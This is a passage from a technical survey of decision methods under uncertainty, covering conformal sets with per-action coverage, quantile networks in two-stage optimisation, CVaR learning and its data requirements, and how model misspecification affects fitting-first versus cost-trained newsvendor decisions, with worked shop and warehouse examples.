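Calibrating each group separately would achieve this if the groups were fixed beforehand. Here the sets determine the actions, and the actions determine the groups within which coverage must hold. A patient whose set contains only COVID-19 goes into quarantine. If calibration widens that set to include "normal", the patient gets further tests instead and leaves the quarantine group, which changes the coverage among those who remain.

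The method handles the loop by updating the sets and the groups together:

1. Give each action a price, a non-negative number that rewards coverage. A higher price produces larger sets for the cases that receive the action.
2. At the current prices, compute the set and the action for every calibration case, and for the new case with a guessed outcome.
3. For each action, find the share of its cases whose outcome lies in the set. Raise the action's price if the share is below 1 − α, and lower it if the share is above.
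4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prices settle, and keep the guessed outcome if it lies in its own set. Do this for every possible outcome.

Step 3 is a gradient step on a pinball loss, as in the regression of Gibbs and colleagues. According to the theorem, coverage among the cases that receive action a is at least 1 − α. If ties do not occur, it is at most

1 − α + (number of actions)/((n + 1) · P(a)),

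where P(a) is the share of cases that receive the action. These sets always give a safe rule, but not always the best one. A rule free to choose its own groups could reserve a specialised treatment for the easy cases, while the sets may send patients near the boundary to the default.

### What the experiments with separate floors found

Zhu and colleagues repeated the X-ray and film experiments with α = 0.05 and 40 random seeds. On the X-rays, the rate of critical errors fell from 3.99% under risk-averse calibration to 0.35%. The table gives the share of patients who received each action.

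| Rule | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | 44.5% | 1.8% | 0% | 53.7% |
| Floor on average | 30.9% | 0.7% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Floor for each action | 4.9% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 91.3% |

Much of the improvement probably comes from sending nearly everyone for tests. The average set contained 3.37 of the four diagnoses, compared with 3.25 for the method with a floor on average, so neither method ruled out much. Ordering further tests has the highest worst-case utility across the four diagnoses, so a hospital could guarantee a utility of at least 4 without a network by ordering them for everyone. On the film data, only the new method had adequate coverage for both actions, and its average utility was within 5% of risk-averse calibration's.

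A stress test reduced the share of one action in the calibration data from 5.3% to 0.1%. Coverage for that action stayed between 92.7% and 93.4%, against 87.1% for the method that guarantees minimum coverage on average. Both are below the intended 95%, although the theorem guarantees at least that much. One possible cause is the optimisation. Zhu and colleagues took 300 steps of fixed length, while their convergence result requires shrinking steps. Another is that the proof relies on the loss having zero slope at its minimum. The loss can jump when a case changes its action, and the slope need not be zero at a jump.

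The method also needs a finite list of actions, because each action has its own price. A chain could restrict its stock to the 41 whole numbers from 100 to 140, and the guarantee would hold for those levels. But if the levels were equally common, it would take about 168,000 calibration cases to bring the upper limit on coverage within one percentage point of the target. The largest list in the experiments had ten actions. Zhu and colleagues suggest replacing the separate prices with a smooth function of the action, but their proof does not cover that version.

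### Searching through predicted quantiles

The max-min rule can compare any number of actions without weakening its lower bound on utility. Whenever the outcome lies in the set, every action achieves at least its worst utility inside the set, so the bound holds whichever action the rule picks. This works when the action does not affect the outcome. For example, a baker's choice of how many loaves to make does not affect demand for bread, but the choice of price does.

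A network can instead predict the 0.9 quantile of the cost for each possible decision. An optimiser that picks the lowest prediction will tend to choose a decision whose risk the network underestimated, so the cost will exceed the predicted quantile more than 10% of the time. Suppose ten decisions all have a true 0.9 quantile of 100, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the ten predictions is 92.3 on average, and with a hundred decisions it is 87.5.

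In two-stage optimisation, a company might, for example, decide which warehouses to open before it knows demand, then assign customers to them once demand is known. The usual method samples several hundred demand scenarios and solves one large problem with all of them, which can take hours. Alcántara, Ruiz and Tsay (2024), in *A Quantile Neural Network Framework for Two-stage Stochastic Optimization*, replace the second stage with a quantile network that takes the first-stage decisions as inputs and outputs 50 quantiles of the second-stage cost, at levels from 0.01 to 0.99. Each training case pairs a random feasible decision with a random scenario, so producing it requires solving only one small optimisation problem.

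A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the solver can represent it exactly, using a few linear inequalities per unit and one yes-or-no variable for whether the unit's output is zero. The solver then searches for the decision with the lowest predicted cost, which can be the mean of all 50 quantiles or an average that gives extra weight to the highest ones.

When Alcántara and colleagues gave extra weight to bad outcomes, the network version took at most about five seconds to solve, not counting the time to train the network and set a tolerance for quantile crossing. The scenario method reached its two-hour limit in almost every case. They calculated the cost of each method's decisions on sampled scenarios instead of using the network's estimate. The network's decisions ranged from 14.3% better than the scenario method's to 12.7% worse, and did best on large problems that the scenario method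 had not finished.

This is good evidence that the decisions can be useful, but it does not show that the predicted quantiles are reliable for the decisions the solver picks. Alcántara and colleagues observed a related problem with quantile crossing, and had to restrict how far the outputs may cross because a solver with too much freedom can reach decisions far from the training data, where the predictions are poor.

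They considered conformal correction and left it out, because adding the same constant to the quantile at every decision does not change which decision minimizes the objective. This reasoning holds when the quantile is in the objective, but not when it is in a constraint, as in *On data-driven chance constraint learning for mixed-integer optimization problems* (2022), which uses quantile networks to keep a quantity within a limit with a set probability. There, a constant correction would change which decisions are allowed. In either case, calibrating on random decisions gives coverage averaged over random decisions, which may not hold for the decision the solver chooses, because the solver does not choose at random.

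Recent work has made the search much faster. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, adds penalties during training that leave the solver with fewer undecided units and tighter bounds. In tests that included a two-stage problem with a quantile network, these penalties cut solution times by up to four orders of magnitude. *DCEmbed* (2026) describes a solver that took 18.8 seconds on a problem with 4,913 scenarios and a network that predicts the cost of each one, while a commercial alternative took 95.5 seconds. Both methods find the best decision according to the network, so they do not correct its errors.

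### Choosing a set or a safety level after seeing the results

Choosing among prediction sets can also break their coverage guarantee, even when each set is valid on its own. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, study a user who has several models and takes the narrowest set for each new case. In their worst-case example, one of K models, chosen at random for each case, returns an empty set and the others return every possible outcome. With K = 20, each model has 95% coverage, but the narrowest set is always empty, so it never contains the outcome. Coverage also fails with independent models. If each of 20 models independently returns an empty set 5% of the time and every possible outcome otherwise, the narrowest set misses 64% of outcomes.

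Users face the same problem when they choose how cautious to be. Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, consider decisions that minimise the worst cost inside a set whose size depends on a robustness level λ. For each λ they estimate the miss rate and the average extra cost compared with a decision made in full knowledge of the outcome. The estimate for either quantity is

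(sum of the losses on the n calibration cases + B)/(n + 1),

where B is the largest possible loss. For misses, B is 1, so 4 misses in 99 cases give an estimate of 5%. If λ is fixed in advance, the estimate is on average at least as large as the true value, because B is at least the loss on the new case.

A manager who plots these estimates for many values of λ and picks an attractive point loses this guarantee, since a point can look attractive just because the calibration data happened to contain few misses or low costs. One safe rule, fixed before seeing the data, is to take the smallest set whose estimated miss rate is at most α. This is conformal prediction.

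### Fresh data and stable selection

The simplest remedy is to make the choice using some of the data and compute the guarantee using the rest. Zhou and Zhu do this for the robustness level. With 999 held-out cases, their error bound puts the estimated miss rate within 4.6 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. Average costs are harder to bound. If a shop could lose as much as 900 in a day, the same bound allows an error of about 40 in the average daily cost, whereas the best stock level in the steady shop costs 17.5 a day on average.

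For two-stage problems, fresh data are easy to generate because the scenarios come from a simulation. The company can fix the solver's decision, draw 999 new scenarios, solve the second stage for each and take the 900th smallest cost. The cost in a further scenario exceeds this figure with probability at most 10%, provided the simulation describes demand correctly. This check measures the decision's risk but does not reduce it. If the company finds the figure too high and searches for another decision, checking that decision on the same scenarios brings back the selection problem.

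Hegazy and colleagues adapt the idea to choosing a model separately for each case. They use a first batch of held-out data to determine which model appears to give the narrowest set for a given x. For each case in a second batch, they rank the chosen model's error among that model's errors on the whole batch, then use these ranks to set the size of the new set. Coverage is then at least 1 − α with no further correction. However, splitting the data leaves fewer cases for calibration, so coverage varies more. With 998 cases split in half, the standard deviation of coverage at level 0.9 rises from about 0.95 to 1.34 percentage points.

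Their other remedy needs no extra data. It chooses a set at random and limits how strongly the choice may depend on what the user has seen. Fix benchmark probabilities b₁, …, b_K in advance, and let the actual probability of choosing set i be at most e^η · bᵢ. If each set misses with probability at most α, the chosen set misses with probability at most

e^η · (b₁α + … + b_Kα) = e^η · α.

With 20 sets, equal benchmarks and e^η = 2, no set may be chosen with probability above 10%, so the best permitted rule picks at random among the ten narrowest. For 95% coverage after selection, each set needs 97.5% coverage, which makes a normal interval 14% wider. Always choosing the narrowest set corresponds to e^η = 20, so each set needs 99.75% coverage and the interval is 54% wider. Random selection can also give two identical patients different sets. A non-random version takes a weighted vote among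 the sets, but this doubles the bound on the miss rate.

Stable selection helps when the models are accurate in different cases. In a simulation where one model was accurate for positive values of the feature and the other for negative values, a single model's sets were about 30% wider than those from stable selection at the same coverage. On three real data sets and one synthetic one, stable selection covered more than the intended 90%, while recalibration on separate data came close to 90% and gave the shortest intervals. Stable selection is hardly practical for the warehouse problem, because ten possible warehouses give 1,024 combinations, and always choosing the one that looks best would require about 99.99% coverage for each combination.

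### Guarantees for a single context

A company that opens warehouses once makes one decision in one context, so a guarantee that averages over contexts may not reassure it much. In Simeone's version of the max-min argument, if the set covers the outcome with probability 1 − α at the company's x, the floor also holds at that x. But for continuous features, no useful method has that coverage for every distribution, so a guarantee for one context needs an assumption, usually smoothness.

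Smoothness assumptions can also help control the error that comes from choosing the decision with the lowest estimate. *Contextual Quantile Minimization for Two-Stage Stochastic Programs* (2025) assumes that the true quantile of the cost and its estimate both change gradually as the decision changes. The estimation error then changes gradually too, so a bound on the error at a finite grid of decisions extends to the decisions in between. If the error is at most ε everywhere, the decision with the lowest estimate has a true quantile at most 2ε above the best possible, since the estimate can be ε too low for the chosen decision and ε too high for the best one.

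Such a bound holds for whichever decision the optimiser picks, so the company needs no fresh data after the search. But the company has to know how fast the quantile can change, which it cannot learn from the data. With ten decision variables, halving the grid's spacing also multiplies the number of points by about 1,000. The conformal floor requires no smoothness assumption, but its failures may be concentrated in the one context the company faces.

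## Theorems on decisions judged by their average loss in the tail

If a cost exceeds a ceiling on at most one day in ten, it can still be arbitrarily large on those days. In the steady shop, the max-min rule stocks 113.2 units and keeps the cost at or below 29.6 on nine days in ten. On the remaining days the cost averages 50.5. If a hotel raises demand to 1,000 units on the busiest 1% of days, the ceiling stays at 29.6 because the cost already exceeded it on those days, but the average cost on the worst tenth of days rises to 837.

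The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst α share of cases. According to *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness*, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has confirmed that expected shortfall will replace value-at-risk (VaR) as the standard measure of market risk.

### Why the tail average cannot be learned alone

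Expected pinball loss is smallest at a quantile, and expected squared error is smallest at the mean. No loss function has its smallest expected value at the CVaR, a result that *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) attributes to Tilmann Gneiting. A small example shows why. Let α = 0.1. Loss A is always 10, and loss B is 20 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. Both have a CVaR of 10, since the worst tenth of B's cases is half 20s and half zeros.

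No loss function has its smallest expected value at the CVaR for every distribution. If one did, its expected value would be smallest at a forecast of 10 under both A and B. If a coin toss decides between A and B, the expected loss of any forecast is the average of its expected losses under A and B, so the best forecast would still be 10. But the CVaR of the mixture is 12.5, because a quarter of the worst tenth of its outcomes are 20s and the rest are 10s.

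Rockafellar and Uryasev got round the problem with a formula that brings in a threshold t:

CVaR_α(L) = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/α }.

The slope of the expression in t is 1 − P(L > t)/α, which is negative when more than a share α of losses exceed t and positive when fewer do. The expression is therefore smallest when t is the VaR. Its value there is the VaR plus the average amount by which the worst α share of losses exceed the VaR, which is the CVaR. For any t, the expression also equals the mean of L plus 1/α times the expected pinball loss of t at level 1 − α.

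The formula leads to a loss function for the pair. For positive losses, one version charges a forecast v of the VaR and a forecast e of the CVaR

[v + max(y − v, 0)/α]/e + log e

when the loss turns out to be y. Whatever the value of e, the best v is the VaR. The bracket then averages to the CVaR, c, and c/e + log e is smallest at e = c. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, recommend losses of this kind for testing which of two competing forecasts of the same risk is better, for example one from a bank's internal model and one from a standard model. *A Joint Quantile and Expected Shortfall Regression Framework* (2017) uses them to fit linear models of both quantities at once. Researchers have also trained a neural network this way, but the joint loss is neither smooth nor convex, and no theory yet covers the resulting forecasts.

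### Training for the worst cases

A company that wants a good decision rule, and no forecast of the CVaR, can minimise the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression directly. Let ℓ(h, Zᵢ) be the loss of rule h on case i. Training looks for the rule and the threshold that minimise

t + (1/(nα)) · Σ max(ℓ(h, Zᵢ) − t, 0).

Only cases whose loss exceeds t contribute to the rule's gradient. With α = 0.01 and batches of 128 cases, that is about one case per batch.

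In the steady shop at α = 0.1, this objective leads to a stock of 119.6 units, compared with the newsvendor's 112.8. The average cost on the worst tenth of days falls from 51.9 to 40.2, while the average over all days rises from 17.5 to 20.5.

The objective counts only the worst tenth of all cases, whichever shop they occur in. If a network sets the stock for both the steady and the volatile shop, nearly all of the worst days occur in the volatile one, and costs in the steady shop count only if they exceed about 80. The best rule under this objective stocks about 138 units in the steady shop, because that makes a cost above 80 there extremely unlikely. This stock level costs 38 a day on average, more than twice what the shop needs to pay.

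### How much data the worst cases need

Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, bound the excess CVaR, which is the CVaR of the trained rule minus that of the best rule in its class. They allow losses with heavy tails, and assume only that the average of ℓ^(1+λ) is at most M for some λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the losses have a finite variance, while smaller values of λ allow an infinite one. For independent cases, the bound is

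(C/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · ((d log n + log(1/δ))/n)^(λ/(1+λ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C depends only on λ, and d is the pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension from sets to functions and grows with the size of a network.

Because of the factor 1/α, moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% multiplies the bound by ten. With λ = 1 the bound falls like 1/√n, so offsetting this increase takes 100 times as much data. Much more data is needed when the tails are heavier. The table leaves out logarithmic factors.

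| Highest moment assumed finite | Rate | Data needed to halve the bound | Data needed to keep the bound when α falls from 10% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (λ = 1) | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 (λ = 0.5) | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 (λ = 0.25) | n^(−1/5) | 32 times | 100,000 times |

Mulumudi and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for samples larger than a multiple of (log N)/α, where N is the number of candidate rules. The hard case is a large loss that occurs with probability p of order (log N)/n. The sample contains too few of these losses to tell which rule incurs them least often. The moment condition allows losses as large as (M/p)^(1/(1+λ)). Multiplying this size by p and dividing by α gives the rate in the upper bound.

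This is a worst case over all losses with the same M, and ordinary losses need much less data. For a normally distributed loss and a fixed decision, the variance of the estimated CVaR is only 5.7 times as large at α = 0.01 as at α = 0.1, so about six times the data is enough.

The constants are also large. Mulumudi and colleagues give an explicit bound for a version of the method that caps each loss at (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)). With λ = 1, α = 0.01, n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the bound is 7.9·√M even without the network-size term. No loss with a mean square of at most M can have a CVaR above 10·√M at α = 0.01, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

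The bound for uncapped losses is flawed at high confidence because its log(1/δ) term depends on an inequality for averages of heavy-tailed losses that the paper states without proof and that is false in general. A counterexample is a loss that equals 7.07·√n with probability 0.02/n and is otherwise zero, so that M = 1. The large value appears in about 2% of data sets, and the estimated CVaR is then too high by at least 6.9/(α√n). But according to the paper's bound for a single fixed rule, the error exceeds 4.6/(α√n) in at most 1% of data sets. Capping the losses removes this problem.

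### One observation can change the decision

Even with a bound on excess CVaR, a slightly different data set can lead to a different decision, as Mulumudi and colleagues prove. They fix α and a number p between 1 and 2, and construct a distribution whose moments are finite up to order p and infinite beyond it. There are two possible decisions, whose losses change with the sample size n.

A variable Z is zero with probability slightly above 1 − α and otherwise has a heavy tail. Decision A loses Z. Decision B loses nothing when Z is zero and γ more than A when Z is positive, except that B's loss is lower by C·n when Z is between n and 2n, for a constant C between αγ and 1. Such values of Z are so rare that A's true CVaR is lower than B's, by a margin that does not shrink as n grows.

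Suppose n = 10,000, α = 0.1, γ = 1 and C = 0.5, with Z positive in 9% of cases. A typical sample has about 900 positive values, so B's total loss is 900 higher than A's. A single value between 10,000 and 20,000 lowers B's total by 5,000. B's estimated CVaR is then 4.1 below A's, and training selects B. If that observation had been zero, A's estimate would have been 0.9 below B's, and training would have selected A.

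The theorem puts the probability of drawing such a sample at no less than a constant times

n^(1−p)/(log n)².

For the numbers above, the probability is about 7 in a million with p = 1.5 and about 1 in 4,000 with p = 1.1. These probabilities are small, but they fall only as a power of n, whereas for light-tailed losses they would fall exponentially. They also hold only for clean data. One mistyped entry of 15,000 would switch the choice from A to B in almost every sample.

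In the construction by Mulumudi and colleagues, both decisions lose nothing in more than 1 − α of cases, so the VaR is zero and the CVaR is the mean loss divided by α. Minimising the mean loss would pick the wrong decision on the same samples, so the construction does not support their claim that minimising the mean avoids this weakness.

The threshold t creates a difficulty that the mean lacks, because a tiny change in the distribution can move t a long way if almost no losses lie near the VaR. The bakery sells at most 60 loaves on nine days in ten and at least 150 on the tenth, so if the hotel orders slightly more often, the VaR of demand moves from 60 to 150. The CVaR hardly changes, because the expression being minimised is almost flat between those values.

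### Medians of blocks

Mulumudi and colleagues propose a truncated median-of-means to protect the estimate from outsized values. The method shuffles the data, splits them into blocks, caps each case's term in the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression, and averages the terms within each block. The estimated objective is the median of these averages. In the example, 20 blocks of 500 cases would confine the outsized value to one block, and the median would still favour A.

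If a share ε of the records is corrupt, the error in the estimated CVaR is at most of order

(1/α) · [(d log n/n)^(λ/(1+λ)) + ε^(λ/(1+λ))],

apart from a factor that depends on M. The method does not make the decision itself stable, because two rules whose CVaRs differ by less than this error can still swap places. Nor does more data remove the second term. With λ = 1, α = 0.1 and 1% of records corrupt, it equals 1 in units of √M for every sample size.

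Computation is a more immediate obstacle. The method searches a grid of rules and thresholds, and a rule with ten weights that can each take 21 values has about 17 trillion combinations. Mulumudi and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for rules with few weights, which excludes neural networks.

Leaving out the largest losses is easier but changes the objective. You and Liu (2026), in *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression*, study the average loss between two quantiles. For a class of regression models, they prove that small changes in the distribution of the data cause only small changes in the fitted model if and only if the method trims the largest losses. Plain CVaR therefore lacks this property. But someone who chose CVaR because of rare disasters may not want a method that ignores them. For a portfolio whose worst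 tenth of losses is spread evenly between 100 and 1,000, leaving out the worst 1% of all losses lowers the tail average from 550 to 505, and for heavier tails the drop can be much larger.

### Two networks, one after the other

A bank or a weather service may need the CVaR as a function of the features x. *Deep neural expected shortfall regression* estimates this function in two steps. The paper works with the lower tail, and changing the sign of the outcome gives the version for losses used here.

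1. Train a quantile network q̂ at level 1 − α with the pinball loss.
2. For every training case, compute W = q̂(X) + max(Y − q̂(X), 0)/α, and train another network to predict W from the features with squared error.

In the steady shop with α = 0.1, a demand of 105 gives W = 112.8, and a demand of 120 gives W = 112.8 + 7.2/0.1 = 184.8. If q̂ is the true quantile, the average of W given x equals the minimum of the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression, so the second network's target is the conditional CVaR.

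This choice of W also reduces the effect of errors in the first step. The average of W has zero slope in q̂ at the true quantile, so a small error Δ in q̂ changes it by only about f·Δ²/(2α), where f is the density at the quantile. If the shop's quantile forecast is two units too high, the average of W is 117.9, while the true CVaR is 117.5. Averaging the demands above the forecast would give 119.2, an error about five times as large. Any fixed error in the quantile raises the average of W and so overestimates the risk. *Expected Shortfall Panel Regression* (2026) uses the same approach in linear models for many units observed over time, and shows that the first step's error does not affect the estimates' distribution in large samples.

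For networks, the theorem bounds the error of the CVaR estimate by 1/α times a sum that includes the second network's approximation and stochastic errors and the square of the quantile network's error. Because both steps use the same data, the sum also includes an unsquared term for the quantile network's stochastic error. Training each network on a separate half of the data removes that term but leaves fewer cases for the second step.

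The proof loses part of the gain from squaring. The theorem measures the quantile network's error by its average fourth power, and no good bound on that exists for neural networks. The paper therefore derives a bound from the mean squared error, but this conversion undoes the squaring. The final rates are still as good as if the true quantile were known, because the second network converges no faster than the first.

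Heavy tails are a greater problem in the second step than in the first. The pinball loss limits the influence of any one outcome, but W contains the full excess over the quantile, multiplied by 1/α, and squared error magnifies it further. The remedy is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to a cut-off k and linear beyond it. This biases the estimate below the true CVaR, which is dangerous because it understates the risk. If the excess has a finite moment of order p > 1, the bias is at most a constant times k^(1−p)/α. A larger k reduces the bias but gives extreme outcomes more influence. The paper's rule of thumb sets k to the standard deviation of the excess times (n/log n)^0.3, which is 6.4 standard deviations for n = 4,096 cases.

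With a suitable cut-off, the Huber loss gives a faster guaranteed rate than squared error. Suppose the theorem assumes that the excess has finite variance, but nothing about higher moments, and that both target functions are built from twice-differentiable functions of at most four inputs. Halving the error bound then takes about 32 times as much data with the Huber loss and 64 times as much with squared error. For light-tailed outcomes, it takes 16 times as much. With the Huber loss, the probability of a very large error also falls exponentially with the size of the error, instead of as a power of it.

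The paper's simulations are consistent with this. They used eight features, a spread that varied with the features, and α = 0.1. Over 200 repetitions with 4,096 training cases, the Huber version was clearly more accurate than the squared-error version when the noise was heavy-tailed, and slightly more accurate when it was normal. Across sample sizes from 2,048 to 9,216, the two-step networks were almost as accurate as versions that used the true quantile function.

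The paper then applied the method to 647,829 monthly rainfall totals from 819 locations in the United States, with α = 0.01. In southern California and along the Gulf Coast, winter El Niño conditions were more strongly linked to the average of the wettest 1% of months than to mean rainfall. The true tail averages are unknown for these data, and the theorem assumes independent cases, but neighbouring locations share their weather.

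Both steps need models that can come close to their targets. For a model in which the quantile and the tail average depend on their own past values, *Estimation and Inference for the Joint Autoregressive Quantile-Expected Shortfall Model* (2026) provides a test of whether the two assumed formulas are correct.

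## Theorems on a model that cannot represent the truth

Even if no member of a model class equals the true conditional quantile function, training with unlimited data still picks the member with the lowest expected pinball loss. When the target is the mean instead, ordinary least squares finds the linear function with the smallest average squared distance from the true conditional mean, whatever shape that mean has. Angrist and colleagues proved that linear quantile regression does something similar for quantiles, except that it weights errors more heavily for some cases than for others.

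### The weighting theorem

Let Δ(x) = q̂(x) − q_τ(x) be the error of a forecast at x. The excess pinball loss at x is, as before, the integral of F(q_τ(x) + t | x) − τ over t from 0 to Δ(x), and F − τ is itself an integral of the density f. Changing the order of the two integrals turns the excess loss into

w(x) · Δ(x)², where w(x) = ∫₀¹ (1 − u) · f(q_τ(x) + uΔ(x) | x) du.

The forecast with the lowest expected pinball loss therefore has the lowest weighted squared error, E[w(X)Δ(X)²]. The weight depends on the density of outcomes between the true quantile and the forecast, and the factor 1 − u makes the density near the true quantile count most. Angrist and colleagues state the theorem for linear models, but the calculation does not require a linear forecast, so the theorem also applies to the best network of a given architecture.

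For small errors, w(x) is about half the density at the true quantile. If the distribution keeps its shape while its spread varies with the features, this density is inversely proportional to the standard deviation. The fit then follows the true quantile more closely where outcomes are less spread out. A group's influence on the fit also grows with its share of the records.

Even if a model class does not contain the true conditional quantile, the member with the lowest expected pinball loss can have exact marginal coverage. Suppose the class allows a constant to be added to every forecast, as a linear model with a constant term or an ordinary output layer does. Raising all forecasts by a small constant changes the expected loss at the rate E[F(q̂(X) | X)] − τ. This rate is zero at the minimum, so average coverage is exactly τ. If the model is wrong anywhere, its forecasts must therefore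 be too high for some cases and too low for others.

### The cost of the pooled stock level

In the chain with one steady shop and one volatile shop, the errors have opposite signs. With b = 9 and h = 1, the daily costs per shop are as follows.

| Stock level | Steady shop | Volatile shop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right level for each shop (112.8 and 138.4) | 17.5 | 52.6 | 35.1 |
| Pooled level (125.8 in both) | 25.9 | 58.2 | 42.1 |

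The pooled level costs 20% more, however much data the chain collects. Most of the extra cost comes from the steady shop, which almost never runs out, so a manager who looked only for shortages would miss most of it.

The small-error version of the theorem gives a poor prediction here. The density at the 0.9 quantile is three times as high in the steady shop as in the volatile one, so the approximation gives the steady shop three quarters of the weight and puts the fit at ¾ · 112.8 + ¼ · 138.4 = 119.2. Average coverage at that level would be only 85.6%, but the best single level must have average coverage of 90%. The approximation is poor because the best single level is 13 units above the steady shop's 0.9 quantile, which is more than one standard deviation of its demand, and the shop's density falls from 0.0175 to 0.0014 over that distance.

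Angrist and colleagues bound the approximation's error in each weight by one sixth of |Δ(x)| times the steepest slope of the density. The steady shop's weight could therefore differ from 0.0088 by as much as 0.0052. The approximation is much more accurate when the shops are alike. With standard deviations of 10 and 12, it gives 114.0, and the exact pooled level is 114.1.

A second theorem in the same paper accounts for 125.8 exactly. Its weights are calculated at the final fit and held fixed, and each is half the unweighted average of the density between the true quantile and the fit. At 125.8, this average density is 0.0073 in the steady shop and 0.0075 in the volatile one. The weights are almost equal, so the fit lies close to the midpoint of the two right levels, 125.6. But the weights depend on the fit, so using them to predict it requires solving for it.

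### Fitting a distribution first or training on cost

The pinball loss is the newsvendor's cost up to a constant factor, so a quantile network trains directly on the cost of its decisions. A forecaster could instead estimate the whole distribution of demand and then compute the best stock from it. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compared three methods:

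- Fitting first chooses the parameters of a distribution by maximum likelihood, meaning that they make the recorded data as probable as possible, and then computes the decision that is best under that distribution.
- Training on cost uses the same family of distributions but chooses the parameters whose implied decision would have cost least on the recorded data.
- Direct choice uses no distribution and takes the decision with the lowest average cost on the record. For a newsvendor without features, that is the sample quantile.

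If the family contains the true distribution, the regret of all three methods falls in proportion to 1/n. In large samples, fitting first is then best and direct choice worst. For any threshold, regret is least likely to exceed it with fitting first and most likely with direct choice. Fitting first does best because maximum likelihood uses all the information in the data about the parameters, whereas the cost of a stock level depends only on how demand is distributed around that level.

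If the family does not contain the true distribution, the order of the three methods reverses. The regret of direct choice still goes to zero. The regrets of the other two converge to limits that are generally positive, and the limit for fitting first is at least as high as the limit for training on cost.

An example with one unknown shows both cases. Suppose the chain assumes that demand is normal with a standard deviation of 10 and estimates only the mean. Fitting the model first means averaging the recorded demands and adding 12.8 to get the stock level. Training on cost instead picks the mean whose stock level costs least on those records. Since every stock level corresponds to some mean, this gives the sample quantile, the same result as choosing the stock level directly. The table gives the approximate average excess cost per day with 100 days of records.

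| Shop | Assumed standard deviation | Fitting first | Training on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | right | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Volatile | wrong (the true value is 30) | 27 | 0.8 |

In the volatile shop, fitting first estimates the mean correctly but stocks about 112.8 units, which is far too few. Training on cost gives a mean near 125.6, which does not describe demand correctly, but adding 12.8 to it gives the right stock level.

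Training on cost cannot lead to the right decision when no parameters of the model do. Suppose the chain fits one normal distribution to both shops together. Maximum likelihood gives a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 22.4 and a stock level of 128.7, which costs 42.3 a day. Training on cost gives a stock level of 125.8, which costs 42.1 a day. Training on cost therefore saves 0.2 a day, whereas the inability to tell the shops apart costs 7 a day.

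In the experiments of Elmachtoub and colleagues, the vendor stocked five products with a shortage cost of 5 and a surplus cost of 1. Mean demand was 3 times the product's number, from 3 for the first to 15 for the fifth, and the standard deviation was always 1. The models had to learn only the factor 3. When they assumed the right standard deviations, fitting first had the lowest regret and direct choice the highest, even with samples of only 10 to 50. When they assumed standard deviations that fell from 5 for the first product to 1 for the last, the order reversed. The order changed gradually as the assumed standard deviations moved away from the truth.

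The theorems also cover decisions that depend on features, but only for two methods, fitting first and training on cost. Their conditions exclude neural networks because they require a single best set of parameters. A network has many equally good sets, since swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves its output unchanged. It is reasonable to expect the same ranking for networks, but this has not been proved.

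### Models that are nearly right

In the 2023 ranking, fitting first goes from best to worst as soon as the model family is even slightly wrong. This sudden change cannot describe a small sample, in which nobody could detect a tiny error in the family. Two later papers study the cases between a correct family and a clearly wrong one.

*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that regret exceeds a given threshold in a finite sample. When the model is wrong, training on cost has a "double benefit": its long-run regret is no higher than that of fitting first, and its regret varies less around its long-run value, with deviations of order 1/n, compared with generally 1/√n for fitting first.

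The variation differs because of the slope of the expected cost. Training on cost targets the minimum over the family, where the slope is zero and small errors in the parameters hardly change the cost. Fitting first can target a point where the slope is not zero. In the volatile shop, for example, each unit of stock added to a level of 112.8 would save about 2.3 a day. With 100 days of records, the estimated mean has a standard error of 3 units, so the expected daily cost varies by about 7 from one data set to another.

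The remaining term in the regret, also of order 1/n, can favour either method. It favours fitting first when the family is close enough to the truth. A model fitted by maximum likelihood can then be less likely to produce a very large regret, even if its long-run regret is slightly higher.

Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, let the model family's error shrink as the sample grows so that they can compare it with the random error from sampling. This is a mathematical device and does not mean that demand depends on the size of the data set. If the model's error shrinks faster than the sampling error, which falls like 1/√n, fitting first is best and direct choice worst. If it shrinks more slowly, the order reverses.

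When the errors from sampling and from the wrong model are of similar size, no method is always best. The expected regret is then the sum of a part due to each error. Fitting first has the smallest sampling part, and direct choice has the smallest wrong-model part. Training on cost falls between them on both parts, and it had the lowest regret in Lan and colleagues' newsvendor simulations of this case.

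Suppose the chain assumes a standard deviation of 10 for the steady shop, but the true value is 11. Fitting first then stocks 1.3 units too few in the long run, which costs about 0.14 a day. Training on cost avoids this bias, but its sampling error costs about three times as much as that of fitting first. Fitting the wrong model is therefore cheaper until the chain has about 135 days of records.

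Some errors in the model hardly affect the decision. Lan and colleagues give an example in which the model is normal with a fixed spread and an unknown mean, but the true density is a normal density multiplied by a factor that increases linearly. The true distribution is not normal, but over the relevant range it is approximately a normal distribution with a slightly higher mean, which the model can represent. For the steady shop, a factor that rises by 0.1 per standard deviation moves the 0.9 quantile from 112.8 to 113.75, and the fitted normal gives 113.82. A statistical test that rejects a model is therefore weak evidence that its decisions are bad.

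Neither of the two 2025 papers covers decisions that depend on features. Lan and colleagues leave that extension, and constraints on the decision, to future work.

### Correcting the errors of nearby cases

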